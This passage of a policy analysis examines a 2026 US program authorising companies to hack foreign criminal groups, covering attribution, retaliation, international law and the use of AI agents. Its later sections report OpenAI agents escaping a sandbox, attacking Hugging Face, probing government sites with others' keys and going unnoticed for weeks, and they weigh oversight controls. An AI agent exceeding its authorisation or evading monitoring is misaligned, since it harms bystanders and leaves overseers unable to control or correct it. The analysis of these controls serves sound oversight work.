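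Justin Sherman, who runs the research firm Global Cyber Strategies, told Defense One that some of this ambiguity is intentional, because it gives the Kremlin a larger pool of hackers to draw on covertly. It also reflects corruption, since an officer might take a cut of a gang's income without giving it orders. The state simply tolerates other gangs as long as they avoid Russian targets, and it can stop tolerating them. In January 2022 the FSB arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil after Washington asked it to act.

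In Southeast Asia, politicians and soldiers often protect the groups that run scam compounds. The Justice Department has implicated officials in Cambodia and Myanmar in its indictments of these groups, according to The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* (2026). State Department officials have also cited evidence linking many of the Chinese gangs behind the compounds to Chinese government projects, though such links do not prove that Beijing directs the scams.

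China also hires companies to help its spies. In August 2025 the United States and twelve other countries accused Chinese firms of supplying cyber products and services to China's intelligence agencies, Global Times (2025) reported. Some contractors also steal for themselves. In 2020 US prosecutors charged hackers at one firm, Chengdu 404, over ransomware schemes as well as break-ins against Hong Kong democracy activists. In 2024 the FBI and CISA described a similar Iranian group that spied for Tehran and, probably without the government's approval, sold ransomware gangs access to American networks.

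### What the presumption does in these cases

Just Security points out that because groups are presumed independent, intelligence agencies must show that a group belongs to a government or works wholly under its direction. A gang proven to spend half its time on state projects could still be a target.

| Group | Reported tie to a government | Likely status under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| FSB officers charged over Yahoo | They work for the state | Off limits |
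| Evil Corp | Its alleged leader did projects for the FSB | Eligible, unless clear intelligence shows the FSB wholly ran it |
| Scam compounds | Officials allegedly protected them or profited | Eligible |
| Chinese contractor that also steals for itself | Sells hacking services to the state | Eligible if the state directs only part of its work |
| Iranian sellers of network access | Also spied for Tehran | Eligible if the state directs only part of their work |

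Steptoe asks at what point criminals who capture a state would count as state-controlled. Under the published wording, they might never count, because the test is whether the government directs the gang, and in a captured state the gang directs the officials. Yet those officials would have a strong personal motive to defend the gang.

Steptoe also notes that Russia's methods are designed to avoid leaving clear intelligence of its involvement. The presumption therefore exposes a government's best-hidden proxies. A government can also expose a group by denying ties to it. According to Global Times, a Chinese spokesperson cited reports that Volt Typhoon, which Washington considers a Chinese state hacking group, was a ransomware gang. If that were true, Volt Typhoon could be a target, but the directors could not rely on China's denial if their own intelligence clearly contradicted it.

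### Two possible mistakes

Officials could mistake state hackers for criminals and attack them, or they could spare criminals because they cannot rule out a link to a state.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who was White House cybersecurity coordinator under Obama, told Defense One that determining a group's exact relationship with the Russian government is "often impossible". Requiring proof that a group is independent would probably protect many Russian gangs and reward Moscow for keeping its ties vague. Daniel thinks presuming independence could instead "call the Russians' bluff". If a company hit known criminals, Moscow could keep quiet or object and risk exposing its connection to them.

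The bluff works only if the targets really are criminals. Daniel warned that accidentally hitting undercover staff of Russia's security services could have much greater consequences. Nick Carr, technical director of Microsoft's threat intelligence center, thinks few organizations can reliably identify who is behind a cybercrime, and that some government agencies cannot (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). He added that the program could reduce this problem if its design improved identification.

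Even if officials identify a gang correctly, an attack on its network could disrupt a foreign intelligence operation that nobody in the gang knew about. Microsoft reported in 2024 that Russian state hackers had used computers infected with Amadey, the criminal malware that police targeted in June 2026, to reach devices linked to Ukraine's military.

The risk grows with the number of operations. If each operation had a hypothetical 1% chance of hitting state hackers by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year would be 26% with 30 operations and 63% with 100. A program meant to increase the number of operations should have a plan for explaining a mistake to a foreign government.

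The presumption is easier to defend when a mistake would do little damage, as in copying a scam gang's list of victims, than when an operation would destroy a network that a Russian intelligence service might be using. The published text sets the same standard for both, but the directors could demand stronger evidence for more destructive operations.

Diplomacy may protect some gangs from these operations. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefly paused Cyber Command operations against Russia while the administration pursued talks on Ukraine, Defense One reports. Around the same time, Trump sent Russian cybercriminals home in prisoner swaps, according to Axios' *Editing Russia out of the U.S. cyber playbook* (2025). Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, expects sensitive talks to influence decisions under the program too.

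### How a government might retaliate

The company would be an obvious target if its role became known. Painter told Defense One that companies could "paint the target on themselves". An adversary could also expose a company that had kept its role secret. Good operational security would help, and Uren thinks it can protect the people involved, but a company that reuses its tools may leave traces that foreign investigators recognize.

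A government might find it easier to punish American businesses that had nothing to do with the operation. China took similar action in June 2026, after the United States added firms to its list of "Chinese military companies". It barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities and took measures against 46 US companies in government procurement, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026).

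In September China threatened to use its Counter-Espionage Law after a CIA official called Chinese companies legitimate targets for spying, as Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reported. If a surveillance operation accidentally reached a Chinese company's server, China might use the same law against American businesses there.

Attacks on infrastructure could do the most harm. Steptoe warns that adversaries who see the program as an escalation might support more aggressive attacks of this kind. Criminals might also retaliate on their own. After the FBI disrupted the ransomware gang ALPHV in December 2023, the gang's administrator encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. Two months later, an affiliate crippled Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. ALPHV had attacked health organizations before the disruption, so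 the FBI's action may not have been the cause of this attack.

Uren considers fears of escalation overblown. He notes that even WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattacks, caused no significant problems for the governments behind them, North Korea and Russia. But this mainly shows that the attacked countries held back, and Moscow or Beijing might react differently to an American attack.

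American operations against Russia are better evidence. In 2018 Cyber Command reportedly cut off a Russian troll farm's internet access around the midterm elections, and no major Russian retaliation became public. This supports Uren's argument, although a private company may be an easier target than the US military.

Cooper and Chertoff think the ban on critical outcomes is probably meant to prevent escalation. The ban should exclude the operations most likely to start a conflict, but a government could still retaliate over a less serious one. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity researcher Coker cites, worries that using the power to destroy computer-controlled infrastructure could affect state-linked systems.

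### Why the United States would be responsible

The main rule is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. It makes a state responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts and governments widely accept this rule as binding, although the articles are not a treaty.

The program seems to meet this test. The White House memorandum requires government control, which helps a company claim the CFAA exemption but also makes the company's operation an act of the United States.

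The United States would probably still be responsible if a company exceeded its approval while carrying out its assignment, because the government claims complete control over the work. In the earlier example of the Portuguese shoe retailer, Portugal could demand compensation from the United States on the retailer's behalf, but it might have no court in which to enforce the demand.

Russia would usually bear less responsibility under Article 8. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for their abuses because it did not have effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By this standard, Russia is not responsible for attacks by a gang it merely tolerates.

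Many countries argue that a state must take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from harming other countries through cyberspace. The United States has said it sees too little evidence that international law imposes such a general duty. That position makes it harder for Washington to justify an operation as a response to another government's failure to act.

The presumption of independence binds American officials but not other governments. An honest mistake about who owned a system would not normally excuse the United States. If an operation broke international law, the injured country could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts. These must be proportionate, avoid force, and aim to make the United States stop or repair the harm.

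### Servers in other countries

Even if the company has identified the right gang, breaking into the gang's server may violate the sovereignty of the country where the server is located. Governments disagree about when a break-in counts as a violation.

The African Union treats any unauthorized access by a foreign state to computers on a member's territory as unlawful. France has taken a similarly strict position on intrusions into French systems. Germany takes a narrower view that excludes intrusions with negligible effects. Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty prohibits cyber operations, but that coercive interference in another state's affairs is illegal. The US holds that hacking a computer abroad does not automatically break international law, but may in some circumstances.

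The US might consider it lawful to copy a gang's files from a server in Paris even if France does not. The memorandum requires the program to respect US international obligations, but the Justice Department will presumably apply the American interpretation of those obligations. The other country's consent would resolve the legal conflict, but asking for it takes time and could expose the operation.

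A country that hosts a server used in an attack can also be drawn into a dispute between others. In August 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity association accused the US government of attacking China through countries including Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called this further evidence of malicious American attacks. A participating company that relayed its traffic through an ally's territory could expose that ally to the same accusation.

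### Foreign reactions so far

Neither China nor Russia appears to have responded publicly to the memorandum. Nobody raised it at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing five days after Trump signed it, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 17, 2026* (2026). Asked about Chinese nationals reportedly detained in Pakistan over illegal call centers, Lin said China would soon launch an international alliance against online fraud. Defense One contacted Russia's embassy in Washington but reported no reply.

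Beijing readily objects when it considers itself the target. In March it expressed "solemn concerns" about reports that the Pentagon might work with AI companies on operations against Chinese infrastructure (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). In August it rejected an American claim that Chinese state hackers used two hacking platforms whose domains the US had seized (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). It also threatened to respond if Japan's shift toward offensive cyber operations harmed Chinese interests (Xinhua, 2025, *China firmly opposes Japan's dangerous moves in cyber field*).

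China has apparently not commented on the memorandum, which fits Uren's view that governments will not complain when somebody hacks their criminals. But no operation under the program has become public, so China has had little to complain about.

It is unclear how allied governments view the program. Britain set up its own National Cyber Force in 2020, partly to disrupt criminals, and said in 2023 that it would rarely use the force where other responses would work better, according to Coker. An ally that hacks criminals itself might accept the program's aim but still object to an American contractor hacking them on its territory without permission.

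### Would other countries copy the program?

In *Going on the offensive*, an article for the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, Bogaciov (2026) warns that treating offensive operations as a normal first choice could fuel escalation and weaken trust. The article is about governments in general. The US program could also set a precedent, because if the United States may authorize companies to hack criminals abroad, other countries can claim the same right.

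China could copy the memorandum almost word for word and let vetted companies attack any independent foreign group that committed "cyber-enabled crime" against Chinese interests. Because China treats some political speech as a crime, the targets might include exiled dissidents or an American group that helps people evade censorship. The US government would find it harder to object to China's use of contractors than to its choice of targets.

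Supporters can reply that Russia, China and Iran already use private hackers without comparable public rules. This is a good argument about those three countries, which don't need an American example, but it is less convincing about countries that have capable hacking companies and have not openly used them to attack targets abroad. The program could make it easier for those governments to start doing so.

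The precedent could also complicate American prosecutions. The Record describes a Chinese citizen who was arrested while on vacation in Italy and extradited to the United States, accused of working for a company that hacked American businesses for Beijing. Experts worry that employees of the American companies in the program could face similar treatment. US prosecutors could argue that the program targets criminals, while the Chinese company allegedly attacked legitimate businesses. But foreign governments may not accept this distinction if the evidence against a target is secret.

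In 2021 the United States joined the Paris Call, a nonbinding declaration that opposes companies hacking back for their own purposes or those of other private parties. The program is compatible with the declaration if officials choose targets in the public interest, but would be less clearly so if companies chose which gangs to pursue largely based on which victims had them on retainer.

Steptoe also warns that foreign governments could hire people who gain experience in the program. This has happened with former government hackers. In 2021 three former members of the US military or intelligence agencies agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve charges over hacking work for the United Arab Emirates. The departments could restrict where companies' staff work afterwards, but Steptoe thinks that too many restrictions would mean only large, established companies could take part.

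## What would AI agents change?

The memorandum's public text neither authorizes nor forbids AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps with little human input. It does not mention AI, though the classified annex might. In the public text's one sentence on automation, the White House instructs the NCC to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", within the law and the memorandum's other requirements.

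This instruction is for the NCC, not the companies, and it follows a sentence about keeping the program's procedures efficient, so it probably refers to office work. Software could check a proposal for missing information, or compare its target servers with a list of networks that other agencies are watching. It could not replace the two directors, who must review every proposal and approve it in writing.

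A company could read "Program elements" to include the hacking itself, but the automation would still have to leave the government in control of the operation. Nothing in the public text requires a person to carry out each step, though. Hackers have long used automated tools, and Trump's reasons for turning to companies include their "scale, speed, and capacity". A company that wanted to use agents could describe them in its proposal, and the directors could accept, restrict or refuse them.

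### Why companies would want agents

Criminals are already using AI tools, which Darkweb IQ considers one reason access to hacked networks has become cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 such tools would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. It thought the most significant development would very probably be the use of AI to find software flaws and write code that exploits them.

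Agents might help companies keep up with these criminals. If a gang used AI to replace its servers within hours, a human team that needed days to find the new ones would soon fall behind.

But if many of the extra attacks exploit security flaws that already have fixes, installing the fixes sooner would also help, and might cost less than hacking the attackers. And a company's agents wouldn't make officials approve its proposals any faster.

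Agents might weaken the case for the program. Its supporters argue that the government has too few hackers, but if agents can do much of the work, the FBI could run them itself. It would then need companies mainly for what they learn from attacks on their customers.

### One approval, thousands of decisions

The directors approve whole operations rather than individual commands, so an agent's speed is not a problem in itself. Problems arise when the agent encounters something the directors did not foresee, such as a second server that the gang shares with an innocent business. A human operator can pause and ask, but an agent may carry on unless its instructions or an outside control stop it.

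Suppose a human team makes 40 decisions a day that could affect somebody's system, a group of agents makes 4,000, and one decision in a thousand is not clearly covered by the approval. The human team would have to consult officials about once every 25 days, and the agents four times a day. If officials took two days to answer each question, about eight questions would be waiting at any time. The company would have to leave its agents idle, let them guess, or ask for a much broader approval at the start. A broader approval would avoid the delay, but it would let the agents make decisions that the memorandum seems to reserve for officials.

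The company's duties to stop and report also depend on a person noticing the problem. If agents work overnight and nobody reads their output until morning, the damage may spread before the company discovers it.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went beyond their instructions several times. The most serious case was a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the agents had first escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them.

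On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, gathering public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials or changes to the agency's systems, and it described most of the activity it had reviewed as routine research. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents then posted some of the SEC's information elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

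In a more worrying case, Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, the department found no effect on its systems, and OpenAI had not confirmed it by the next day. Transluce also found misuse of other government sites, including the Justice Department's, though it could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI.

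Earlier in September, independent researchers had linked similar agents to activity on a public FBI site for crime statistics. The agents used other people's access keys but did not reach any private records. They also left their queries and one person's key in a university's web log that anyone could read. An agent that left such a record during a covert operation could reveal both the target and the company.

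OpenAI was slow to notice. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that the incidents on government sites took place without the company's knowledge. Nolan describes edits that agents made to a chemistry wiki from May to July, which outside researchers found. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for investigating and disclosing such behavior, together with six reports of earlier cases. Hours after the disclosure of 25 September, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident it had added enough safeguards.

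OpenAI's review covered these agents' internet use during training and evaluation, not an approved hacking operation, and the agents did little harm to the government sites. A company in the program would have strong reasons to watch its agents more closely. But its agents would also have tools for breaking into systems and permission to use them, so a similar lapse could do far more damage. If a model's developer can miss its agents' behavior for weeks, a small contractor using the same model might miss it too.

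### Who pays when an agent oversteps

Cooper and Chertoff, lawyers at Jenner & Block, argue that an agent that bypasses its operational limits, its guardrails or human oversight is "by definition" outside government supervision. The company's claim to the CFAA exemption and its defense as a contractor both depend on that supervision, so it could lose both for whatever the agent did without it. Crowell & Moring expect autonomous tools to outpace human oversight quickly, which would make such breaches more likely and could lead a company to lose its bond or face lawsuits "at machine speed". For example, one error repeated across 200 servers could produce 200 claimants before anyone noticed.

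An AI agent can depart from its instructions and still act within the government's approval. For example, it might skip a confirmation step that the company had set up for itself, yet touch only the approved server in the approved way. Because the government ordered that result, the company could probably keep its defense against a lawsuit, although it might have broken its contract and put its bond at risk. An agent can also follow its instructions perfectly and cause damage that the approval does not cover, such as when an employee enters the wrong address.

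Criminal charges would be harder to prove than a civil claim. The CFAA's main offenses require intentional access or intentional damage, and a company could argue that it never meant its agent to enter a stranger's computer. Courts have barely begun to consider how intent applies to autonomous software. In a negligence suit, the computer's owner would only have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, not that it acted intentionally. After the events of 2026, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent overstepping.

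The company could reduce this risk by asking the directors to approve the agent as well as the target. The approval could name the model, the tools it may use and the decisions it may make on its own. If the agent caused harm by doing what the directors had lawfully authorized, the company would have a much better defense. The approval would not help if the agent broke its limits, because those limits would be part of what the directors had authorized.

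### Keeping the approval meaningful

The published text sets no rules specifically for agents, but the directors could add them to the operating procedures. For example, the entry standards for companies could require tests of an agent before its first operation.

The most useful safeguard is probably a narrow approval that lists the systems an agent may enter, what it may do there and when the permission ends. Separate software that the agent cannot change should block everything else, because the agent may misread or fail to follow an instruction to stay within bounds. The Hugging Face attack shows that technical barriers can also fail, so people still have to monitor the agent.

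In the earlier ransomware example, a company watching a foreign server found that it was also copying files from a server in Ohio. A human team might take days to copy many of those files, while an agent could copy them all in minutes. In that case, the directors could divide the decisions as follows.

| Event in the example | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| New messages appear on the approved server | The agent may copy them |
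| Files turn out to come from the Ohio server | Software blocks access; a person stops the operation and notifies the NCC |
| Messages reveal an attack planned for that night | The agent flags them; a person alerts the NCC at once |
| The company wants to disable the server | The directors approve in writing; a person gives the final order |

This division gives agents more freedom to watch than to destroy. It would slow them somewhat, but mostly when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

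Logs would let officials check what happened. The company should record every action in a place the agent cannot alter, and ideally send the record to the NCC as the operation runs. No official could read thousands of entries a day, so the NCC might need software to flag suspicious ones. That would be a sensible use of the automation clause. A complete log could also help a court decide whether the company had followed orders.

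Finally, a person must be able to stop every agent at once, and must be on duty whenever the agents are running. In the example of 4,000 decisions a day, agents working around the clock would make about 28 decisions in the ten minutes it might take a supervisor to notice a problem and react. The supervisor therefore can keep errors from growing but cannot prevent all of them. The company should also plan how to stop safely, because abandoning an operation halfway could leave a bystander's system worse off than finishing it would. If the supervisor works for the company, commercial pressure may discourage stopping, so the directors might want a government official to be able to stop the agents too.

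### Whether AI companies would allow it

Participating companies would also need a model they could use for hacking. Many developers restrict hacking in their terms of use, and some of their models refuse requests that look criminal. A model can't reliably check whether federal officials authorized an intrusion, so an approved one can look exactly like a crime. If developers allowed hacking for anyone who claimed to have authorization, criminals would claim it too. A developer willing to support the program would probably have to verify participating companies and give them special accounts.

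Developers have so far been more open about defense. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement on 10 September that waives its $15 monthly license fee for federal, state, local and tribal governments and halves their usage charges. It also offers more support to public-sector cyber defenders. The agreement is with the government, so a contractor using OpenAI's models for an intrusion would presumably need its own terms.

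In 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made exceptions to its usage policy so that selected government agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. Analyzing messages stolen from a gang might fit such an exception. Disabling the gang's servers would be allowed only if Anthropic accepted that an operation with the directors' approval was not malicious.

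A developer's refusal might not keep agents out of the program. A participating company could download an open model and run it on its own computers, where the developer could not monitor the agents or cut them off. The company and the directors would then be responsible for all the safeguards.
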